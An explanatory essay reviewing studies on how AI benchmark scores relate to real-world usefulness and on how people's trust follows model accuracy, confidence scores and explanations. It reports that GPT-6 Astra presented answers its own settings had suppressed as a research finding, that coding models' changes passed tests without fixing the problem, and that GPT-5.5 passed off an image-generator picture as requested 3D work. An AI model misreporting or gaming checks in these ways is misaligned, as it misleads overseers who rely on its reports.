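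The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that each played a patient and consulted one of the chatbots. These simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right action in 57.3%. But their choices were far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did, whereas people given the same scenario made different choices.

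On scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher, people scored only two to three points higher at choosing what to do and about the same at naming conditions. If simulation were a good guide, people's scores would also have been about ten points higher. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise and do not rule out a modest relationship.

The trial also doesn't settle whether a model with a better exam score will help people more, which is what a buyer would most like to know. The researchers tested whether exam scores predict which scenarios people get wrong, and three models with similar results among users are too few to answer the buyer's question. The trial does show that a high exam score does not guarantee good results for the public.

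### Code that passes its tests

In programming, experts can inspect the model's work directly. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The model writes a change meant to fix each problem, and automated tests check it. In a real project, a change also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the software.

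METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in March 2026 in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The changes came from five models, ranging from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a given change, and they judged each one as they would in their own projects, except that they ignored whether it included new tests.

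One objection to using maintainers as the standard is that they are inconsistent. To measure this, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model's changes pass the tests on 50 of 100 problems, and maintainers accept 17 of those changes. The corrected acceptance rate is 17% divided by 0.68, or 25%, and the gap between tests and maintainers shrinks from 33 points to 25. The actual gap averaged 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 after it. Even with the correction, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed.

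The correction is rough because it rests on only 47 human-written changes. By the usual approximation, the true acceptance rate for such changes could be between about 55% and 81%. In the example, the gap would then be between 19 and 29 points, so inconsistency among reviewers can explain some of the gap but not most of it. METR points out that maintainers might have recognised some of these changes because they were already part of the software. If so, 68% is too high and the corrected gap is somewhat too large.

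The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes were badly written, for instance long-winded or at odds with the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the software, and others did not solve the reported problem. Tests like these don't measure style, so a complaint about style shows only that maintainers care about more than the score covers. A change that passes the tests without fixing the problem is more worrying, because the tests are meant to check that the problem is fixed. Whether they do so is a question of construct validity. Maintainers accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from its predecessor, but they also found more that had passed the tests without fixing the problem. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality.

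METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the complaints. Scores from the tests also rose 9.6 points a year faster than scores from the maintainers, but METR treats this as weak evidence because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, when only the leading model of each period is counted. The gap between the two scores appeared in all three projects. It may help explain why an earlier METR study found, to its researchers' surprise, that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools in early 2025, when the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

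Automated tests can also be too harsh. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers checked 27 problems and found only one for which they would have accepted a change that failed the tests. It seems to be more common in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic programming tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, based on an audit in which AI agents and experienced engineers looked for flaws. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so correct work fails, while others check so little that incomplete work passes.

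The leading models' pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones, amounting to at least a tenth of all the tasks. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

### The programming interface and the chatbot

Even a flawless benchmark may test a slightly different product from the one people use. Developers usually run benchmarks through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send questions directly to the model. Most of the public uses a website or app, where the company can place hidden instructions, filters and other software between the person and the model.

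Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by sending the same questions through the API and the chatbot websites within seconds of each other. They used samples from nine benchmarks and asked every question five times. On average, the models scored 3.4 points higher through the API. Two attempts at the same question also agreed slightly more often through the API (96.9% of the time) than on the websites (94.8%).

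A difference of 3.4 points is small compared with the 60 points that separated the models from their users in the Oxford trial. But it is an average of large and small gaps, and in some cases the website scored higher. The largest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The test uses posts in which someone describes a quarrel and asks who was in the wrong, and pairs each post with a version that reverses the moral position. A model loses marks if it sides with the writer both times. Haiku did this much more often on the website, where a person with a real quarrel would be likely to ask.

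The order of the models also differed between the API and the websites, mainly among models with similar scores. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders, averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a harder knowledge test where scores ranged from 12% to 63%.

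On the social bias benchmark BBQ, for example, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). Wang and colleagues used 200 BBQ questions, so the lead through the API amounted to fewer than three questions. A buyer should have ignored a lead that small even if the website results had agreed with it.

Companies could in principle avoid the problem by testing the API with the website's settings, but this did not close the accuracy gap when Wang and colleagues tried it with versions of the hidden instructions that had become public. The API's answers became about as inconsistent as the website's, while the average size of the gap, counting gaps in either direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing how randomly the models chose their words, or how long they reasoned, did not reliably close the gap either.

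The researchers cannot tell whether the companies run exactly the same model in both places, so some of the gap may come from differences between models. They also switched off web search and other tools where they could, and instructed Gemini not to search. Someone who uses ChatGPT with web search may get better answers than either measured score suggests. The result is best taken as a reason to test the product people will use, with its ordinary settings.

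### Newer models and revised work

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and the newest model in METR's review was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both the data and the model are old by the field's standards. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR concluded in November that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Bean, Payne and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users will benefit or the gap between benchmark scores and users' results will grow.

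Evidence from medicine is still limited, since much of the newer work uses written cases without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) examined a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies overall. In some cases of a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for example, it advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours.

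The researchers also varied what the patient's family and friends thought of the symptoms. When family and friends played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care. A real user could easily repeat such a remark, so how users describe a case may affect the advice even when they include all the symptoms. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* also tested models without users. The newer GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers to questions about breathing problems, but all three models tested made major safety errors. That study's researchers say the results do not establish that patients can safely use the models unsupervised.

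The evidence about paid work is better, and includes work that the models could revise. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. Human judges compare the AI's work with the original professional's, and count it as a success if a client would find it at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. The top model, Claude Fable 5, had up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent, acting as a demanding client, criticised its work until that agent accepted it or the money ran out.

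This partly answers the objection that agents get no feedback. The center found that criticism improved the results, although it came from another AI and not from a client who knew what they wanted. The center had also given the newer models better software and larger budgets, so the models account for only part of the rise. About five in six projects still fell short.

Human judging is expensive, and the center tried to replace it with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the AI judge passed far more projects than people did: 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that was made with an image generator instead of from the 3D model the client had asked for, which a judge could notice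 only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so its scores were useful for comparing models but badly overstated how many projects a client would accept. This failure suggests caution about METR's gap of 24 points, because a correction worked out on older models may not fit newer ones.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model had one attempt, no human help and about as much background as a new employee would get. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements in the scoring guides Epoch had written for its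 staff. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

Some of the failures would have been serious if missed. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A manager who read only the report might have believed it, and checking would have meant going back through the experiment. Because people have to check for errors like this, meeting 65% of the requirements does not save 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues add that the models may have met the easier requirements first.

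In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability, compiled from many benchmarks. But Epoch is a single small organisation with high standards for research and design, and the models worked alone. An office that accepts rougher work, or has someone to correct it, could reasonably find the same output good enough.

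Benchmark scores match usefulness more closely in showing which models are stronger and which tasks they do well. In the October test, the leading commercial models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, for which benchmarks are easiest to build. Models that anyone can download struggled even with this work, and they are also six to seven months behind on Epoch's benchmark index for cybersecurity.

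The best model was good enough to use on one task, making basic charts. Epoch had originally included this task but removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing it lowered the scores a little, since the models had not yet mastered the remaining tasks. Epoch's staff now leave some of their routine chart-making to AI.

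## Does people's trust follow a model's accuracy?

Epoch's staff learned which work they could leave to AI by trying it on their own tasks. Most people who use a model have less evidence. They may know its stated accuracy, the figure its developers report from held-out data. With use, they also form an impression of its observed accuracy, which is how often they have seen it be right. Several experiments have tested how much these two figures affect people's reliance on a model, but fewer have tested whether people rely on it in the right cases.

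### The speed-dating experiments

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to each predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read a profile of one dater, which included what the dater valued in a partner and how they had rated the other person. Participants then guessed whether the dater wanted to see the other person again, saw a model's yes-or-no prediction, and could change their guess.

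The first experiment split 1,994 people into five groups. Four groups read that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and the fifth saw no figure. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions. To keep the stated accuracies true, the researchers trained four models that had those accuracies when tested on 500 held-out daters, then used 40 dates on which all four gave the same answers. If people who read 95% followed the model more often than people who read 60%, the figure itself must have been the reason.

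Yin and colleagues measured reliance in two ways:

- agreement fraction = final answers that match the model's / all answers
- switch fraction = answers changed to match the model's / answers that at first differed from the model's

If someone first disagrees with the model on eight of 20 dates and then changes two of those answers to match the model's, their agreement fraction is 14/20 (70%) and their switch fraction is 2/8 (25%). The switch fraction better isolates the model's influence, because this person would have agreed with the model 60% of the time without seeing its predictions.

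During the first 20 dates, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. There was little difference within each of these two groups. The stated accuracy explained only about 6% of the variation in how often participants switched to the model's prediction (effect size 0.061).

After 20 dates, a screen showed each participant their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. Over the remaining 20 dates, the effect of stated accuracy on switching fell to 0.014, which was still statistically significant, but only because the sample was so large. The effect on the agreement fraction fell from 0.036 to 0.007.

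People in every group followed the model more after the feedback, even those who had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Yin and colleagues think that participants compared the model's performance with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model, so the feedback showed nearly everyone that it had done better than they had.

The second experiment, with 757 people, tested whether the result depended on the 80% figure. Participants read that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, and then saw it get either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. The stated accuracy still affected how often people followed the model after it got all 20 right, but the researchers detected no such effect after it got 55% right.

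The third experiment, with 1,042 people, directly compared different levels of observed accuracy. Participants read that the model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% on the first 20 dates, and then all saw the same predictions for the last 20. The better the model had done, the more often people switched to its answers, whichever figure they had read. Stated accuracy also had some effect at every level of observed accuracy, even 55%, so the second experiment may have missed a small effect because its two stated figures were closer together.

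Yin and colleagues worry that people give too much weight to a handful of cases. Sixteen right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A figure of 90% from 500 cases is accurate to within about three points, provided that those cases resemble the new ones. So a participant who had read 90% and then saw the model get 16 of 20 right had little reason to change their mind. But a model that was really 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 attempts. A participant who saw only 11 right could fairly conclude that the held-out data had been a poor guide to these dates, and could reasonably disregard the stated figure to a large extent.

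People who had been told the model was 60% accurate still followed it less than people who had been told 90%, even after it got 20 out of 20 answers right. A model that is 60% accurate would almost never do that, so the result should have led them to doubt the stated figure.

People's trust also depends on how they encounter a model's errors. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The system was wrong on 18 photographs for every participant. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. Those who made corrections gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and reported less trust in it, even when it improved from one round to the next. Honeycutt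 and colleagues suggest that fixing an error makes it more memorable. Yin's participants saw only a total, not which predictions were wrong, so they probably had a milder experience of the model's mistakes than most real users do.

### Confidence scores and claimed accuracies

Accuracy describes a model's predictions as a whole. Many models also give a confidence score, which estimates the chance that a particular prediction is right. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) added these scores to the speed-dating task. The 1,224 participants saw scores that were either all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1. They also read a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, and saw the model get 55% or 95% of the first 20 dates right. After each answer, they estimated the chance that the model's prediction was correct.

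The table gives the effects during the last 20 dates, in standard deviations.

| What differed between groups | Belief that the predictions were right | Switch fraction | Trust reported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores, low or high | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stated accuracy, 60% or 90% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Observed accuracy, 55% or 95% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

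High confidence scores changed people's stated estimates about the predictions but not how often they followed them. Rechkemmer and Yin suspect that participants used the score as a starting point for their own estimate, since both were on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who had asked only for these estimates would have wrongly concluded that confidence scores increase reliance.

All groups saw the same predictions for the last 20 dates, and 80% of them were right. Models with high confidence scores were therefore no more accurate than models with low scores, and participants lost nothing by ignoring the scores. The experiment also compared models whose scores were generally high with models whose scores were generally low, and did not test whether people follow a single model more on its high-confidence predictions than on its low-confidence ones, which is the purpose of a confidence score.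 *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which displaying confidence calibrated people's trust but did not improve their decisions, because they could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people understand an accuracy figure. Participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones that paid writers had made up. Without help, they were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The model was right 87% of the time. People who saw the model's answers were right 62% of the time, and those who were also told that the model was about 87% accurate were right 75% of the time.

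Other groups saw the same answers with a false accuracy figure of 70%, 60% or 50%. Lower figures made people follow the model a little less. But even the group that read 50% followed it more than the group that saw no figure, although 50% accuracy on a question with two possible answers is no better than random guessing. When the researchers added that 50% meant the model was correct "5 out of 10 times", people followed it about 10% less, and the effect of giving a figure largely disappeared. Developers could easily express a percentage as a count in this way.

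It remains unclear whether showing people an accuracy figure, whatever its value, makes them rely on a model more. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw no figure behaved much like those shown an accuracy of 60% or 70%. Lai and Tan's study had only 80 people in each group, and participants could hardly do the task unaided, which may have made them more willing to accept guidance.

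The misunderstanding also helped Lai and Tan's participants. The model was actually 87% accurate, so people who followed it more after reading that its accuracy was 50% also judged more reviews correctly. Whether someone relies on a model too much depends on how accurate the model and the person are, and on which predictions the person follows.

### Following a model in the right cases

Suppose two doctors, Ana and Ben, each judge whether 100 scans show a fracture, and then see a model's answers. Both agree with the model on the same 60 scans, and the shared answer is right for 50 of these. They disagree with the model on the other 40, where either the doctors or the model must be right because there are only two possible answers. Among these 40 scans, the model is right on 18 of the 20 sharp ones but only six of the 20 blurred ones. Ana adopts the model's answer on the sharp scans, and Ben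 adopts it on the blurred ones.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 80% | 80% |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% |
| Followed the model when it was right and they had disagreed | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Followed the model when it was wrong and they had disagreed | 2 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 58% |

Each doctor alone would have been right on 66 scans, and the model alone on 74. With the model, Ana does better than she or the model would have done alone, while Ben does worse than he would have done without it. Neither of Yin and colleagues' measures can distinguish Ana from Ben. Only Ana's trust is calibrated, since it is high on the sharp scans and low on the blurred ones. Telling Ben that the model was 74% accurate would not have helped him, but giving him separate figures for sharp and blurred scans might have.

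Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, propose a trust coefficient that compares a person's answers with both the model's answers and the truth. It uses mutual information, a quantity in bits that expresses how much one set of answers reveals about another. Dividing by the average time per answer gives an information transfer rate (ITR), and the coefficient is

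T = ITR(person, model) / ITR(person, truth).

A value of T above 1 means that the person's answers follow the model more closely than the truth, which Schmidt and Biessmann take as a sign of excessive trust. If half of the scans contain fractures and both kinds of error are equally common, T is 0.87 for Ana and about 15 for Ben.

In their own experiment, online workers sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The workers never saw the model's predictions, but some saw three highlighted words that pointed towards its answer. With one method of choosing the words, the workers' answers carried 0.072 bits per second of information about the model's predictions and 0.060 about the correct answers, so T, the ratio of the two, was 1.2. T was 0.71 for workers who saw no highlighting.

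The coefficient has three weaknesses. Schmidt and Biessmann say that it takes account of how long people hesitate, but the same average time appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. A high value does not prove that the model influenced anyone, since sarcasm, for example, might fool both a person and a model. Their comparison of people who had help with people who had none deals with much of that problem. Finally, T grows without limit as a person's answers approach guesswork. Ben's score of 15 mostly reflects how weakly his answers relate to the truth, so it does not mean that he trusts the model 15 times as much as he should.

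*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Its baseline is the score from always following the model or never following it, whichever is higher. For the scans, always following the model is better and gets 74 right. The benchmark is the score the ideal decision-maker would get by choosing between the doctor's answer and the model's on each scan, knowing how often each tends to be right on that kind of scan. The ideal decision-maker would choose as Ana does and get 82 right, so a doctor and the model can gain at most eight right answers over the baseline by working together.

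Now take a third doctor, Cleo, who starts with the same answers as Ana and Ben. She follows the model on 30 of the 40 disagreements and pays no attention to whether the scan is blurred. On average, her score is

50 + (3/4 × 24) + (1/4 × 16) = 72.

That is ten below the benchmark. To divide up the loss, Guo and colleagues ask how well anyone could do who followed the model exactly as often as Cleo. The best choice would be to follow it on all 20 sharp scans and ten of the blurred ones, which gives 50 + 18 + 3 + 7 = 78. So Cleo loses four right answers by following the model too often, which they call reliance loss. She loses another six by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. (They report both as shares of the possible gain of eight, or 0.5 and 0.75.)

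A general warning to trust the model less would lower Cleo's score unless it also helped her see which answers to doubt. She follows the model on 75% of disagreements, and the ideal is 50%. But if she cut back to 50% and still ignored the blur, her score would fall to 70. If she always followed the model, it would rise to 74.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to existing experiments and found that how well people judge when to rely on a model can matter more than how often they rely on it. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with a model's help. They followed the model more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

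In Lai and Tan's data, the model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have improved on always following it. Participants in every condition did worse than they would have by always following the model. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and models do better together. They also find that participants who saw the 87% figure had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw highlighted words. They attribute this to the figure showing how the predictions relate to the truth. This explanation is a little puzzling, since the same figure appeared beside every review and could not have shown which predictions were wrong.

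In the first speed-dating experiment, nearly all participants were less accurate than the model. Someone who is less accurate than a model and can't tell its good predictions from its bad ones should always switch to the model's prediction, yet the average switch fraction stayed below about 60% in every group. Participants who followed the model more because they had read a high accuracy figure were probably right to do so.

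The method requires a record of what people would have answered before they saw the model's advice, and few workplaces keep one. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews. Guo and colleagues mainly used an estimate known to be too high, and confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious one.

### Chatbots that argue their case

Yin and colleagues warn that the speed-dating results may not hold for experts, for decisions with serious consequences or over longer periods. The participants were laypeople, and little depended on their answers. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference in the first experiment, but it could total at most four dollars. The model also gave only a yes or no, whereas chatbots can argue for their answers.

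Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had American psychology students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a GPT-4.5 chatbot. The researchers told it to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, so the share of students who switched to its answer is comparable to a switch fraction.

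When students learned the right answer after each conversation, 95% deferred to the chatbot that had always been right, 80% to the one that had been right half the time, and 61% to the one that had always been wrong. Among a second group, who got no feedback, the shares were 90%, 88% and 89%, so students deferred to a chatbot that had given four wrong answers in a row about as often as to one that had always been right.

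The students felt unsure about these fifth questions. In another experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues instead used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. They also assigned feedback at random. The table shows how many students the chatbot talked out of a correct answer.

| | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
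|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be chance. With feedback, students' reliance did follow the accuracy they observed. This protected them from the bad chatbot, but not from the good one when it argued for something false. After only four successful conversations, two thirds gave up an answer they had been about 95% sure of. A chatbot's past accuracy is evidence about its next answer only if whatever made the earlier answers right still applies, and here the researchers had changed the chatbot's instructions.

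Conversation added to the effect. Of the students who had a conversation with the chatbot, 42% adopted the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message presenting it as correct. Students' trust started high and fell only when feedback exposed errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected students to be wary at first and to gain trust as the chatbot proved reliable.

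Students were somewhat sensitive to the truth. In the first conversation, before the chatbot had any record, it persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but they followed both equally. Asking users whether a chatbot makes mistakes may therefore reveal little about whether they will act on those mistakes.

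This was a harsh test, because ordinary chatbots are not instructed to mislead, people can usually look things up, and the conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute. But the condition without feedback is realistic, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and they may wait years to find out whether advice on diet or a career was good.

Designers can try to make users more careful by marking the uncertain words in a chatbot's answer or withholding a direct answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites experiments in which these measures made people follow wrong advice less. But they often took more time, and did not reliably make people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Users may have become more sceptical of the advice in general.

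### Doctors

Expertise helps people notice a model's mistakes to some extent. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

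Even the most experienced readers got more than half of those cases wrong. According to the review, the figures shouldn't be applied directly to practice, since the researchers made up the suggestions. A product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would presumably also lose its users' confidence if they found out. But the radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and a hospital trying out a good product will often see the same.

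Doctors may also rely on a model too little, which would help explain why AI alone has sometimes done better than doctors using it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial of 50 doctors in which the median diagnostic score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial of treatment decisions, according to *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, doctors with a language model did significantly better than doctors without one, but no better than the model alone.

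These results suggest that doctors rejected some good advice, but they don't prove it. As in the Oxford trial, the model may have given worse answers when the doctors described the cases than when the researchers did. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what advice each doctor received and what the doctor thought before receiving it.

Evidence from actual consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients and looks for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. The researchers tried to identify which consultations had involved the chatbot from the clinical notes alone, and did hardly better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between consultations with and without the chatbot. They consider this compelling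 evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot had written. The notes cannot show whether the doctors weighed its assessments and reached the same conclusions independently, or paid them little attention.

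## Do explanations help people judge a model?

A doctor who knows that a model is correct on 74% of scans still has to decide whether to believe its output for the next one. An explanation, meaning any information about why the model gave an output, might help. It can come from the model itself or from a separate method.

The argument for explanations starts from the fact that a model can score well on past data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorts messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It got 94% of held-out messages right, but it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out messages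 came from the same groups and had the same quirks, so people could not detect the problem from the score.

The researchers compared this classifier with a second version, trained after they had removed many of the irrelevant words from the data. The second version was less accurate on held-out messages, at 88.6%. But on web pages about the two subjects, which neither version had been trained on, it got 69.0% right and the original only 57.3%. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the version that did worse on the web pages. Workers on Mechanical Turk, who were not machine learning experts, mostly picked the second version after seeing which words each had used.

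### How LIME works

The workers saw explanations from two methods. The better of these was LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), which Ribeiro and colleagues had developed. It explains one prediction at a time and needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it. For a piece of text, it works as follows:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
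2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model that adds up a number for each word, using only a few words, so that its totals come as close as possible to the recorded probabilities.

The fit in the last step minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where z is an altered copy, f(z) the original model's probability, g(z) the simple model's total and π(z) the weight. The numbers attached to the words are the explanation.

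Suppose a model gives a short message a 90% probability of being about atheism. Without the word "Posting" the probability falls to 30%, without "faith" it rises to 95%, and without both it is 35%. Starting at 35%, adding 60 points if the message contains "Posting" and subtracting 5 if it contains "faith" gives all four probabilities. A reader can see from these numbers that the prediction was decided by "Posting", a word irrelevant to the topic.

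For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture. They also acknowledge that the simple model is meant to hold only for inputs close to the original, so an explanation of one prediction may not apply to the next. To check that the explanations matched the models, they tried LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words mattered, and it recovered more than 90% of those words.

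### The husky experiment

In the best-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever the background was snowy or light, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from the wolf-and-husky classifier. Eight were right, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which left visible only the patches that had counted towards the prediction. After that, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the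 snow.

The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The fall in trust is also weaker evidence than it seems, because explanations that made people distrust every model would have had the same effect. The number of students who identified the snow is more convincing, because they had found the actual fault. But the students already knew that a classifier can rely on the background, and the fault was obvious. The experiment did not show whether explanations would help people without that training, or people using a model that was mostly sound.

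### Accuracy and highlighted words

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to play the part of a social media administrator who looks for offensive tweets. Each participant first judged 15 tweets alone and then judged the same tweets again with a classifier's answers beside them. The classifiers had accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. (The researchers made the last one by training a good classifier on reversed labels.) Some participants saw four highlighted words in each tweet that had really driven the classifier's answer, some saw four words chosen at random, and some saw no highlighting. The 286 valid participants then filled in a trust questionnaire, with these average scores out of five:

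| Classifier's accuracy | Words that drove the answer | Random words | No highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more for trust than explanations do. The table supports this, but much of the effect comes from the 3% classifier, which is too inaccurate for anyone to sell. Between the two plausible classifiers, trust differed by 0.1 to 0.5 points. At 76% accuracy, highlighting random words instead of the real ones changed trust by 0.4 points. The table shows more clearly that highlighting never raised trust above the level without it.

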